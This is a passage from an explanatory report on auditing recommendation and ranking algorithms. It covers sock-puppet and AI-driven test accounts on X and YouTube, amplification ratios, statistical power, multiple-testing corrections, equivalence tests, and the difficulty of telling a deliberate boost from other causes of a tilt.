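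On some sites, an auditor can get a personalised list without an account, because the site can recognise a returning browser by its cookies, small files that the site stores in the browser. Chandio and colleagues compared logged-in YouTube accounts with browsers that kept only YouTube's cookies. They found no significant difference in the popularity, variety or topics of the recommended videos. The test was small, with four sets of recommendations on each side. Its margin of error for popularity was about a million views, on averages of 8 to 9 million, so it could have missed a difference of around a tenth.

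The same result suggests a risk in scraping without logging in. A scraper that keeps its cookies between queries may be training a sock puppet by accident, so its later results could depend on its earlier ones.

### The amplification ratio

Some platforms offer a comparison feed themselves. X has a ranked feed called For You and a chronological one called Following, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. An auditor can open both from the same account and compute the amplification ratio:

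amplification ratio = share of a kind of post in the ranked feed / its share in the chronological feed

If 46 of 200 posts in the ranked feed are political (23 per cent), compared with 40 of 200 in the chronological feed (20 per cent), the ratio is 1.15. Researchers usually subtract 1 and report this as an amplification of 15 per cent. Because the figure is relative, a large amplification of something rare may add very few posts.

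Some studies count the people who see a party's posts instead of the number of times the posts are shown, which can reverse the result. Suppose ten users each see one post by a party in the chronological feed. In the ranked feed, eight of them see two each and the other two see none. The number of showings rises from 10 to 16, an amplification of 60 per cent, but the number of people reached falls by 20 per cent. *Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) found this pattern on a simulated version of Twitter. The ranked feed showed far-left users 34.4 per cent more posts by members of parliament from a far-left French party, but 9.7 per cent fewer of those users saw any such post.

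The ratio's main weakness is that the two feeds draw on different pools of posts. The chronological feed contains only posts from accounts the user follows, while the ranked feed also includes posts from strangers. Suppose 15 per cent of posts from followed accounts and 22 per cent of posts from strangers are right-leaning, and the platform fills half of the ranked feed from each pool at random. Right-leaning posts then make up 18.5 per cent of the ranked feed, an amplification of 23 per cent, even though nothing in the ordering favours the right.

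An auditor who knows whom each account follows can remove the strangers' posts and compute the ratio again. In the example, the amplification drops to zero. But that calculation could miss a real boost, because the platform also chooses which strangers' posts to add. If an operator promoted a particular person, the effect would probably be largest among users who don't follow them. The ratio is therefore best reported both with and without strangers' posts.

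### AI-driven accounts on X after the 2024 election

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) made comparisons both between accounts and between feeds. They planned to run 1,120 accounts on X, controlled by the language model GPT-4o, from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. Many failed X's verification at sign-up, so only 826 ran, for an average of 13 days each. The researchers recorded over 200,000 showings of posts.

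The accounts used 14 personas, eight left-leaning and six right-leaning. Each persona had an age, gender, race, education level and home city drawn from census data, and one of the Pew Research Center's political types. When a post appeared, GPT-4o read it along with a description of the persona and chose to like it, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it.

Under the plan, each persona had 80 accounts, divided at random into four groups of 20. One group's profiles matched the persona. Each of the other three differed from it in one trait that X could observe or guess: location (from the IP address), age (from the declared birth date) or gender (from the display name). GPT-4o received the same persona description for all four groups, so an account with a woman's name could still react to posts as the man in its description would. Any systematic difference in its feed would then come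 from the name.

Each account was scheduled to open each feed four times a day, for about ten minutes each time. Sessions started at random times, so differences in timing would average out across accounts.

The table gives the amplification by type of post. An asterisk marks figures that chance could explain.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | All accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
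|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| By widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

Toxic posts had the highest overall amplification, but they were rare, and their share rose only from 3.9 to about 5.4 per cent. The share of political posts rose by more percentage points, from 38 to about 43 per cent.

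The row for right-leaning posts is the most relevant to a hidden objective. Right-leaning posts gained almost equally among right-leaning and left-leaning personas, while left-leaning posts gained in neither group. If X had only given people more of what they agreed with, each side's posts would have gained among that side's personas. A boost for one political side would produce the observed pattern, but so could a wider pool of posts, as in the example above, or a score that only predicts reactions. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio measures the whole change from switching feeds, not the effect of ranking alone.

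The Following feed may not have been a neutral baseline. It held more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, although most of the personas leaned left. The accounts initially followed people from a page of X's own suggestions and added almost nobody afterwards. If those suggestions leaned to one side, the lean would appear in both feeds, and the ratio between them would understate it. The news after a Republican victory could also explain the imbalance.

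The margins of error are probably too narrow. Morosini and colleagues calculated them by resampling personas, which is the right unit because accounts with the same persona behave alike. But with only eight personas on one side and six on the other, this method tends to understate the uncertainty.

### Effects of age, gender and location

Morosini and colleagues measured the effect of the three profile changes by subtracting each type of post's share in the Following feed from its share in For You, then comparing this gap between groups of accounts. Averaged over all personas, the changes had little effect. Of 18 effects (three changes for each of six types of post), two were statistically significant. An older declared age raised the gap for toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered the gap for polarising posts by 1.6 points. Chance alone would produce about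 one such result in 18 tests, and neither effect remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Gender had no significant effect on any type of post, which may mean that X ignores gender or that it doesn't guess gender from names.

Real effects can cancel out and leave an average near zero. If an older age adds two points of toxic content for one persona and removes two for another, the average is zero. Morosini and colleagues therefore estimated each effect separately for each persona. Of the 252 results, 26 were significant, about twice the 12 or 13 expected by chance. They also tested all the persona effects together, which guards against picking out striking cases afterwards. For all six types of post, they rejected the hypothesis that every effect was zero.

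This is moderately good evidence that X's response to a profile depends on the rest of the user's behaviour. The six types overlap, since a right-leaning post is also a political one, so a single chance fluctuation can produce several significant results. Each group had only about 15 working accounts per persona. Morosini and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory and advise against interpreting the individual effects.

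### Twitter during the 2022 midterms

An earlier audit found a rightward shift with a much simpler design. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) created 20 accounts on X, then called Twitter, before the 2022 midterm elections. Half the accounts began by following one Democratic Senate candidate, and half by following one Republican. Each then added up to twelve accounts a day, either from Twitter's suggestions or from people its existing contacts had retweeted. The accounts never liked or posted anything. From 2 to 25 November, they copied the first 50 posts of each feed twice a day. Twitter's restrictions left two accounts with incomplete data, and the other 18 collected 90,544 posts.

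The researchers scored each author from −1 (left) to +1 (right) by whom that author retweeted. The ranked feed shifted the average author score 0.12 points to the right. Whom an account followed had a much larger effect. Accounts with right-leaning contacts saw authors 1.54 points further right than accounts with left-leaning contacts did.

The left-leaning accounts' feeds could have shifted to the right without Twitter showing them more right-wing authors. The ranked feed reduced election content for these accounts from 30.5 to 24.9 per cent of posts. If six of ten authors score −1 and four score 0, the average is −0.6. Replacing one left-wing author with an apolitical one moves the average to −0.5, a change nearly as large as the observed shift. The chronological feed was also further left than the people these accounts followed were on average, so part of the shift brought the feed closer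 to that average.

Neither explanation works for accounts with neutral or right-leaning contacts, because the ranked feed moved them away from the centre. Accounts with right-leaning contacts also saw at least one election rumour in 28 per cent of ranked sessions, compared with 14 per cent of chronological ones. The ranked feed showed all three groups more posts by politicians. The overall share of these posts rose from 2.9 to 5.4 per cent, an amplification of about 83 per cent.

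The two audits show a tilt in the same direction, even though they were run two years apart with different kinds of accounts. But they don't provide independent support for a boost, because both compare a ranked feed with one that draws on a narrower pool.

### The same platform, a different answer

Audits of YouTube have often contradicted one another. Several found that it steers viewers towards popular, mainstream videos, while others found that it leads them to more extreme ones. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, who reviewed these audits in the first version of *How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems* (2023), suspected that the auditors' choices were partly responsible for the disagreement.

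In their experiment, each account first watched 32 training videos, either fringe videos on subjects such as the flat earth, averaging 25,000 views, or popular videos on the same subjects, averaging 5.9 million. The account then opened one more video on an unrelated topic and followed the recommendations from there for ten steps. Changing all 32 training videos altered the average popularity of the recommendations by 0.8 to 1.8 million views beyond the difference between twin accounts, while changing only the video that came after them altered it by 1.5 to 2.9 million.

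The number of steps mattered even more. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6 million at the tenth, where they also came from a narrower range of channels. An auditor who stopped after one step could report that YouTube promotes popular videos, while one who continued for ten could report that it leads users towards obscure ones. Other choices, such as watching a tenth of each training video instead of all of it, made no detectable difference. Chandio and colleagues did not repeat the conflicting audits with matching settings, so their results show only that design choices could have caused the contradictions.

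Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined two other choices, the number of accounts a sock puppet follows (its friends) and the number of posts it reads per session. They trained a model on the behaviour of volunteers to predict likes and retweets, then used it to rank posts for 6,363 real French accounts over 15 days. Both of their feeds contained only posts from friends, so any difference between the feeds came from the ordering. The median age of the posts shown is one measure of that difference:

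| Simulated accounts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 friends | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Realistic numbers of friends | 47 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| First 10 posts of a session | 25 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| First 50 posts of a session | 67 minutes | 4.5 hours |

When a user follows few accounts, the two feeds look alike because they have few posts to choose from. If those accounts have posted 30 times and the user reads 30 posts, both feeds show the same 30. An audit using test accounts that follow few others will therefore understate what ranking does to most people, since three-quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150 accounts. Very short sessions will overstate it, because the feeds differ most at the top. The volunteers' median session was 30 posts.

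The length of an audit can also change its conclusion. On their first day, Morosini and colleagues' accounts saw 21.7 per cent fewer left-leaning posts in X's ranked feed than in the chronological one. The difference was statistically significant, and auditors who stopped there would have reported that X suppresses left-leaning posts. Over the first week, the gap shrank to 6.2 per cent, which chance could explain.

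The choice of denominator can also change the result. For Duskin and colleagues' left-leaning accounts, links to unreliable websites fell from 0.7 per cent of posts in the chronological feed to 0.1 per cent in the ranked feed, but rose from 3.8 to 9.0 per cent of all links. Their share of links rose because Twitter's ranking removed most links of every kind, including a larger proportion of the reliable ones.

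### Do test accounts behave like people?

Traditional sock puppets follow a script, such as opening every video that the platform recommends, which few people do. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that scripted accounts on YouTube encountered more and more misinformation after watching some, whereas studies of real browsing histories found that recommendations were not the main route to extreme videos. A scripted audit can show what a platform would recommend to someone who accepted every suggestion, but not how many people see those recommendations.

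AI-driven accounts can react to the content of each post. In a second TikTok audit described by KInIT, software transcribed each video and the language model GPT-4.1 identified its topic and the position it took. The account watched, liked and saved the video if both matched the account's interest, and otherwise skipped it within a second or two. In a test on 350 videos, the model identified the topic correctly at least 95 per cent of the time and the position at least 90 per cent. A fixed rule determined the account's reactions in this audit, whereas Morosini and colleagues let the model choose them.

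GPT-4o still did not behave much like a human user. It reacted to 63 per cent of posts, mostly by opening the replies, although it was told to react to only one in five. It liked 5.8 per cent of posts, compared with about 0.5 per cent for Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's volunteers, though they were a different group of people at a different time. GPT-4o also followed only 13 new accounts in over 240,000 decisions, and it made each decision without remembering the previous post.

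Morosini and colleagues reply that their accounts need to behave identically, and realistically enough for X to personalise their feeds, but don't need to imitate a person perfectly. This is a good defence of the comparisons between accounts. If GPT-4o opens the replies under too many angry posts, it does so for the younger and older profiles alike, so the excess cancels out unless X uses age differently for people who read a lot of angry replies.

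The defence is weaker for the amplification figures. X may have treated all those opened replies as interest in angry posts and shown more of them, so the 39 per cent amplification of toxic posts could be partly a response to GPT-4o's habits. Duskin and colleagues avoided this problem by using passive accounts, which never react to posts. These accounts show what the system does when its only information about a user is whom they follow, but they cannot show how a feed adapts to a user's reactions.

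How long a test account spends on each post is also hard to control. TikTok can treat a few seconds on a short video as a sign of interest, so KInIT's software had to work fast enough for the account to skip unwanted videos in time. On X, GPT-4o had to process even the posts it ignored, so viewing time reflected the software's speed as well as the persona's interest.

No program can give a new account the years of history that many real users have. Platforms also try to detect automated accounts, and an operator that recognised an auditor's accounts could show them a cleaner feed than its real users get. Chandio and colleagues tested whether one possible sign of automation, loading videos by URL instead of clicking on them, changed the recommendations, and found that it did not. Comparing the test accounts' feeds with those of a panel of real users would be a more general check.

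## How large must an audit be to find a small tilt?

Suppose an auditor runs two groups of test accounts that differ only in declared age, and compares the share of right-leaning posts in their feeds. The shares will differ a little even if the platform ignores age, because no two accounts see exactly the same posts. The auditor therefore picks a threshold and reports a tilt only if the difference exceeds it.

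An audit can raise a false alarm by reporting a tilt that does not exist, or it can miss a real tilt that stays below the threshold. The power of an audit is its chance of finding a tilt of a given size, so an audit with 80 per cent power misses such a tilt one time in five. Researchers conventionally plan for 80 per cent power and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no tilt (the 5 per cent level).

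These defaults don't suit every audit, because a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) therefore separates certifying a violation, where a false accusation is the worse mistake, from screening, where a missed violation is worse. A very cautious rule can miss most violations. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on auditing AI models' test scores, reports simulated audits with a planted advantage of ten points. The stricter of two rules raised a false alarm in at most 0.4 per cent of audits without an advantage, but it caught the planted one only 5 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 11 per cent on another. A plain confidence interval caught it 96 and 100 per cent of the time, respectively.

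### Accounts per group

The size of audit that an auditor needs depends on how much accounts differ from one another anyway. Let σ be the standard deviation of the share between accounts in the same group. With n accounts in each group, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of

standard error = σ × √(2/n)

At the 5 per cent level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80 per cent of the time, the true tilt must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.8 standard errors, the multiplier that *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), an experiment on software downloads, also uses. Solving for n gives

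accounts per group ≈ 15.7 × σ² / effect²

If σ is 5 percentage points, finding a tilt of 1 point takes 15.7 × 25, or about 390 accounts per group. Because the effect is squared, halving it quadruples the number of accounts:

| Accounts per group | Smallest tilt the audit would usually find |
|---|---|
| 20 | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 2.0 points |
| 390 | 1.0 point |
| 1,570 | 0.5 points |

With 20 accounts per group, the auditor has about a 10 per cent chance of finding a true tilt of 1 point. A significant result would overstate the tilt at least threefold, because the observed difference must be at least 3.1 points to be significant. About one in 20 of these significant results would also point in the wrong direction. A large tilt reported by a very small audit is therefore likely to be exaggerated, if it is real at all.

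The auditor has to estimate σ, and a pilot with identical accounts is a good way to do it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing AI software, recommends adding a margin to the sample size because the pilot's estimate is uncertain. For outcomes such as views or sales, a few hits can make σ very large. In the download experiment, the smallest detectable effect on the average was about 83 per cent of average downloads, but on the median it was only 0.4 per cent of median downloads.

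An auditor needs far fewer accounts when comparing two feeds of the same account, because habits that affect both feeds cancel out. Suppose the shares in an account's ranked and chronological feeds have a correlation of 0.8, and σ is 5 points in each. About 80 accounts are then enough to find a 1-point gap between the feeds, compared with about 780 in total if each feed came from separate accounts.

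The audit of X was planned with 1,120 accounts. By the same arithmetic, the margins of error that Morosini and colleagues published for it imply a minimum detectable effect of about 2.8 points for age on political posts and 1.1 points for age on toxic posts. The gap in toxic posts between X's two feeds was only 1.15 points, so an older profile would have had to roughly double or eliminate it for the audit to detect the effect reliably.

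### Many posts from few accounts

An audit may record thousands of posts per group, but posts from one account are not independent evidence. An account that follows an angry commentator will see that person's posts every day. Statisticians measure this with the intra-account correlation, ρ, the share of the total variation between posts that comes from differences between accounts. If each account supplies m posts,

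equivalent number of independent posts = total posts / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 100 accounts with 200 posts each and a ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 199 × 0.05, or 10.95, so the 20,000 posts carry about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. An auditor who treated all 20,000 as independent would underestimate the standard error by a factor of 3.3. In a comparison between two groups of accounts, this would raise the false alarm rate from 5 to about 55 per cent.

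Reading further down each feed soon adds little information. With 50 posts per account, the 100 accounts are already worth about 1,450 independent posts, and reading more from the same accounts can't raise that above 2,000. Doubling the number of accounts doubles the information. In an early audit of Twitter described by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, Bandy and Diakopoulos ran eight accounts and collected 50 posts from each twice a day for 30 days. That is up to 24,000 posts, but with a ρ of 0.05 they would be worth only about 160 independent posts in a comparison between accounts.

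The right unit depends on how the auditor assigned the thing being tested. Morosini and colleagues assigned each account's age, gender or location at random within its persona, so they calculated the margins of error for those changes by account. If they had given every account of one persona the older age and every account of another the younger one, they would have had only two independent units, however many accounts they ran.

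### Searches and products in a rank regression

Scraped lists raise the same problem, because the same products turn up in many searches. Suppose a shop has 30 products of its own and each appears in 100 searches, so the regression has 3,000 rows for them. If one of these products has some appeal that the auditor didn't record, it will rank well in all 100 of its rows. With a correlation of 0.3 between rows for the same product, the 3,000 rows carry only as much information as about 98 independent ones. Rows from the same search are also related, since one product can rise only if another falls. The standard errors should allow for grouping by product and by search.

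The number of favoured products often limits the audit more than the number of rivals does. Suppose the ranks of comparable products have a standard deviation of 20 places, and each product counts once. With 30 favoured products and 30 rivals, the minimum detectable effect is about 14.5 places. With 3,000 rivals, it is still 10.3. The auditor can't add more favoured products, so the practical ways to find a smaller boost are to use better controls, which reduce the unexplained variation, and to compare the same products over time.

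An auditor usually learns more from new searches than from repeating old ones. Waldfogel's weekly repetition of the same 100 searches was useful for dating a change, but 40 weeks of data did not give him 4,000 independent searches. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) makes a similar point about audits of the brands that AI models recommend. Several published audits asked each question only five times. In simulations that compared two conditions on a single question, with five runs per condition, the chance of detecting a large effect was only 15 to 23 per cent. For a medium effect it was 5 to 12 per cent, little better than the false alarm rate. Detecting a large effect took 15 to 25 runs. When the analysis pooled many questions, about three runs of each were usually enough.

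No short formula gives the power of a regression when products and searches overlap, but an auditor can measure it by planting a boost, as *CleanScore* did with test scores. The auditor marks a random set of products as favoured, moves them up three places in the scraped lists and checks whether the regression detects the change. The auditor repeats this with many random sets, and the share detected is the power to find a boost of three places. Running the same test without moving the products gives the false alarm rate.

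More data can't fix a bad comparison. If a rank regression leaves out an important feature, as in the simulation by Reimers and Waldfogel, a larger audit only narrows the margin of error around a wrong estimate, which can make that estimate look more convincing.

### Many tests at once

Morosini and colleagues tested three profile changes on 14 personas, which makes 42 tests for each type of post. Even if X ignored profiles, about two of the 42 would be significant at the 5 per cent level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 88 per cent. A reader who hears only about the one striking persona cannot tell how many others the auditor tried.

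The number of significant results is more informative than any one of them. For left-leaning posts, seven of the 42 tests were significant, which would happen by chance in about one of 200 such audits if the tests were independent. They were not quite independent, because each persona's three altered groups shared one comparison group, and a quirk in that comparison group's feeds could have made three results significant at once.

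The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 per cent level by the number of tests. With 42 tests, each result must be significant at the 0.12 per cent level, and the number of accounts needed to find a 1-point tilt rises from 390 to about 830 per group. Morosini and colleagues used a milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among reported findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5 per cent divided by the number of tests, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. With 18 tests, the limits for the two smallest p-values were about 0.003 and 0.006. Their two significant average effects had p-values of 0.024 and 0.031, well above those limits.

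Repeated audits also need correction for multiple testing, as Cen and Alur point out in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, and the correction is harder to apply when the number of audits isn't known in advance. An auditor who checks the data every evening and stops at the first significant result is also running many tests. The simplest protection is to name one main comparison before collecting any data. The auditor can still explore the other comparisons, then use new accounts to test any that look interesting.

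### When an audit finds nothing

Suppose the auditor with 20 accounts per group observes a difference of 0.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.6 to +3.6 points. The difference is far from significant, but the data are compatible with a tilt of 3 points as well as with no tilt. "No significant tilt" here means only that the audit was too small to distinguish between the two.

An auditor who wants to support a claim that a ranking system has no meaningful tilt needs an equivalence test. The auditor first chooses a margin, the smallest tilt that would matter, and then runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction, of the hypothesis that the true tilt is at least that large. If both tests reject it at the 5 per cent level, the auditor may conclude that any tilt is smaller than the margin. This happens when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the tilt lies between the negative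 and positive values of the margin.

With 390 accounts per group and an observed difference of 0.2 points, the 90 per cent interval runs from about −0.4 to +0.8. The platform would pass with a margin of 1 point but not half a point. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that a tilt is below 1 point when it is actually zero, the auditor needs about 430 accounts per group, slightly more than an audit planned to find a tilt.

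The choice of test also decides who benefits from poor data. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence tests for compliance audits because an ordinary test passes a biased system when there is little data and fails a system over a difference the regulator would tolerate when the dataset is very large. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the firm, which gives it a reason to provide more data. Cen and Alur compare this choice to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes compliance, a platform gains nothing by supplying evidence and may gain by withholding it, whereas a presumption of non-compliance encourages the platform to supply evidence.

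People may disagree about the margin, and an auditor could choose it after seeing the results. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of language models, avoids this by reporting the smallest margin that the data would support:

smallest margin = size of the observed difference + 1.645 × standard error

This calculation makes one null result from the audit of X more useful. A male display name changed the gap in right-leaning posts between the two feeds by −0.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.6. The smallest margin within which the audit can place the effect is therefore about 1.4 points either side of zero. The gap was about 3.5 points, so the audit gives reasonable evidence that the name did not account for most of it. The name could still have changed the gap by a point.

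### A boost in a few places

An operator can limit a boost to some users. Suppose a platform favours one candidate in the feeds of only 5 per cent of its users, and raises the candidate's share of those feeds by 10 points. The candidate's average share across all users rises by only half a point. By the formula above, an auditor whose accounts represent all users would need about 1,570 accounts per group to detect that rise. An auditor who correctly guessed which users to imitate could detect the 10-point effect with a handful.

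If a boost affects a fraction f of the cases, the average effect is f times the boost's size, and the required sample grows by a factor of 1/f². A boost that lasts three days of a 30-day audit therefore takes 100 times as much data to find in the monthly average as one that lasts all month. Testing each day separately avoids this dilution, but the Bonferroni correction for 30 tests raises the minimum detectable effect by about 40 per cent, and each test also uses only one day's posts. Daily testing is usually better if the auditor expects a short, strong boost, and worse if the boost is weak but lasts.

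Averages can also suggest a political preference where the ranking has none. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti simulated a ranking based only on predicted reactions. Across the whole population, it appeared to amplify the mainstream right more than the mainstream left, as an earlier study inside Twitter had reported of the real system. When the researchers divided users by political leaning, they found that the ranking favoured posts each group already agreed with. An auditor should therefore choose the groups before the audit and include enough accounts in each to support a separate conclusion about that group.

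### Formal procedures for auditing feeds

Cen and Alur describe any audit that relies only on a system's inputs and outputs as a hypothesis test with four parts: the evidence (the inputs tried and the outputs observed), a rule for turning it into a verdict, a tolerance for false alarms, and a model of how the system produces its outputs. The ideal rule has the highest power of any rule that stays within the tolerance, although such a rule does not always exist. Auditors most easily overlook the model, but without some assumption about how the data arise, neither the false alarm rate nor the power has a definite value.

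*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) applies this approach to rules of the form "the platform should treat these two users similarly". *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) extends it to comparing the platform's feed with a baseline, such as a chronological feed. For each of n real or invented users, the auditor obtains both feeds and estimates the statistical distribution that generated each one. The platform fails the audit if the two estimates differ by more than a threshold for any user.

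The procedure needs no access to the code, but it assumes the platform will run both feeds for the auditor on request. It also assumes the posts in a feed are independent draws from a known family of distributions, such as the bell curve. Real feeds violate independence when one post affects which others appear, for instance through a rule against showing the same author twice. The procedure's guarantee is also only approximate, though it becomes more accurate as feeds get longer.

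Cen and colleagues allow a false alarm rate of up to 1/n for each user tested. With 100 users and the maximum rate of 1 per cent, a platform whose two feeds had the same distribution would still fail the audit about 63 per cent of the time if the tests were independent. To keep the overall rate near 5 per cent, the rate for each user would have to be 0.05 per cent. A pass means only that the auditor could not tell the feeds apart. Passing is easy when the feeds are short, and even a trivial difference leads to failure when they are long enough.

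In *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, Huleihel and Refael (2022) set two thresholds so that a platform doesn't fail over trivial differences. With a chosen probability, the test must pass the platform if the average difference between its feeds and the reference feeds is at most ε₁, and fail it if the difference is at least ε₂. There is no guarantee for differences between the thresholds. They model the feed as a Markov chain, in which each post can depend on the one before it, instead of assuming that successive posts are independent.

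They also prove how much data is sufficient, up to unspecified constant factors. If ε₁ is zero, the number of samples needed per user grows more slowly than the number of kinds of content, and it falls as the auditor adds users. Tolerating a small difference requires more samples, because it adds terms that grow in proportion to the number of kinds of content and that extra users do not reduce. The auditor must also wait until every kind of content has appeared often enough. If one kind makes up one post in 1,000, seeing it 100 times takes about 100,000 posts.

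The proof assumes that the chain stays fixed during the test and that the auditor sees both feeds for every user. Huleihel and Refael concede that getting both may be difficult in practice. They average over users because a test based on the most easily influenced user might raise too many alarms, and because anyone could create fake users to distort it. But averaging can hide a boost aimed at a few users.

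### Telling a biased recommender from a noisy one

Even an honest recommender makes bad suggestions, partly because it tries out items to learn what people like. In *Detecting Sponsored Recommendations*, Krishnasamy, Sen and colleagues (2015) asked when a group of users could tell these mistakes from hidden advertising. In their model, a biased system picks from a small pool of advertised items with probability γ, and otherwise recommends as usual. Users report only whether each suggestion suited them.

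The average share of bad suggestions is a poor guide to bias, because random exploration and hidden advertising could produce the same share. Suppose 100 users each receive ten suggestions, and 400 of the 1,000 are bad. If random exploration of a catalogue of 9,000 items caused them, hardly any item would attract more than two complaints. If eight hidden advertisements caused them, each would attract about 50. Krishnasamy and colleagues' algorithm therefore counts complaints per item. After each round t, it adds up the t largest counts and classifies the system as biased if the total exceeds a threshold. It includes one more item each round because the users don't know how many items the system is promoting.

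Krishnasamy and colleagues proved that the chance of a miss falls exponentially with γ times the number of users, if the pool is small and most of the advertised items don't suit most users. In simulations based on ratings from Amazon, Netflix and MovieLens, 70 to 100 users were enough to detect eight promoted items among roughly 9,000. But the bias was blatant, because those items made up 35 to 45 per cent of all recommendations. With the better of two thresholds, the algorithm could handle a pool of up to about 25 items.

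The proof assumes that an honest system's errors are independent across users and items. An honest system that mistakenly overrated one film for everybody would produce the same cluster of complaints as an advertisement. The method also relies on the promoted items being bad. If an operator promotes its own products only to people who would find them acceptable, few users will complain, and collecting more feedback will not expose the boost.

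## What would show that a measured tilt was an objective?

A ranking system can cause a large, statistically significant tilt that nobody intended. An auditor who suspects a hidden objective therefore has to consider what else could have produced the same lists.

### Different objectives, same order

Ranks show only which of two scores is higher. An operator could double every score, add 10 to each or take their logarithms without changing any list. In a weighted sum of predicted reactions, weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply produce the same order as weights of 1 and 27. At best, an auditor can learn the ratios between the weights.

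Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, proved that these ratios are unique in principle. If two weighted sums order every possible combination of predicted reactions in the same way, their weights can differ only by a common factor. But real posts cover few of those combinations. When Li and Gao rebuilt X's ranking formula in a simulation and tried 2,083 sets of weights, 1,489 of them ordered the posts almost as X's published weights did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. X cut its reply weight from 13.5 to 5 between the versions it published in 2023 and 2026. In the simulation, the old and new weights produced orders with a correlation of 0.995, so an auditor who saw only the lists would hardly have noticed the change.

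A suspected feature is even harder to isolate when it usually occurs together with an innocent one. Suppose a feed either ranks posts by predicted replies, or ranks them by general interest and adds 5 points for posts by party P.

| Post | Party | Predicted replies per 1,000 views | Interest | Interest plus boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| B | P | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| C | Other | 5 | 5 | 5 |
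| D | Other | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both rules produce the order A, B, C, D, and they will keep producing the same order as long as party P's posts draw more replies. Suppose party P then publishes a dull notice of a meeting (E), with 2 predicted replies and an interest of 1, and another party publishes a provocative post (F), with 10 predicted replies and an interest of 3. The reply rule puts F first and E last, while the boost rule puts E third and F last. The auditor can tell which rule the feed follows only from posts like these, where party P's post is predicted to draw fewer replies than another party's.

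The same problem arises when a score may contain both terms:

score = w × predicted replies + ψ × (1 if party P, else 0)

If party P's posts always have exactly 4 more predicted replies than the others, their total advantage is 4w + ψ, where w is the weight on predicted replies and ψ is the boost for the party. A weight of 1 with no boost, a weight of 0.5 with a boost of 2, and a weight of 0 with a boost of 4 all give the same advantage, so the auditor can't distinguish them. If the link is strong but imperfect, the auditor can separate the two terms with enough data. With a correlation of 0.95 between party and predicted replies, an ordinary regression needs about ten times as many posts to estimate ψ as precisely as it would with no correlation. The auditor also rarely sees the predicted replies, only the actual ones.

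### Other ways to produce a tilt

Party P's posts may rank higher because more users want to see them. Or users may react to the posts without wanting to see them, and a model trained on reactions will rank them higher. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, describe a recommendation as the joint result of the algorithm, the data that trained it and the user's own history. They argue that a measure based only on the recommendations can't assess the algorithm, because any of the three could be responsible. For example, someone who watches only dog videos will get a narrow feed even from a system that gives everyone else plenty of variety.

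The candidate pool may also lean towards party P before the system scores anything. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* allows for part of this by comparing the posts a user saw with those published by the accounts the user follows. If those accounts published 1,000 posts and the user saw 100 of them, a group that published 200 of the 1,000 would have a proportional share of 20 posts seen. If the user saw 26 posts from that group, the amplification is 30 per cent. This corrects for how much each group publishes, but it doesn't cover posts the platform adds from accounts the user doesn't follow.

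Past ranking can also sustain a tilt, because the followers and reactions that party P gained from high ranks last year help its posts today. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, which covers posts from 2007 to 2019, could not separate engagement from exposure because Twitter did not yet provide view counts.

Random prediction error can also create a tilt, even when the predictions are right on average. In *Algorithm or Creative?*, Pal and Susarla (2026) simulated an advertising auction that shortlisted, for each user, the 50 advertisers out of 500 with the highest predicted click rates. Gender had no effect on the true click rates. When they added noise to the predictions for one advertiser, and only for women, women's share of that ad's showings rose from 43.1 to 61.5 per cent. This happened because an overestimate can lift an ad onto the shortlist,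 while an underestimate has no effect if the ad would have missed it anyway. The noise was much larger than they considered plausible for a real platform, but the same effect could favour a party whose posts are harder to predict.

Campaigns and sellers also adapt to the ranking. If party P's staff are better at writing posts that start arguments, its posts will rise even under a rule that treats every party alike. An auditor whose accounts are included in one of the platform's experiments could measure a tilt that most users never experience and that disappears when the experiment ends.

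### Twitter's own experiment

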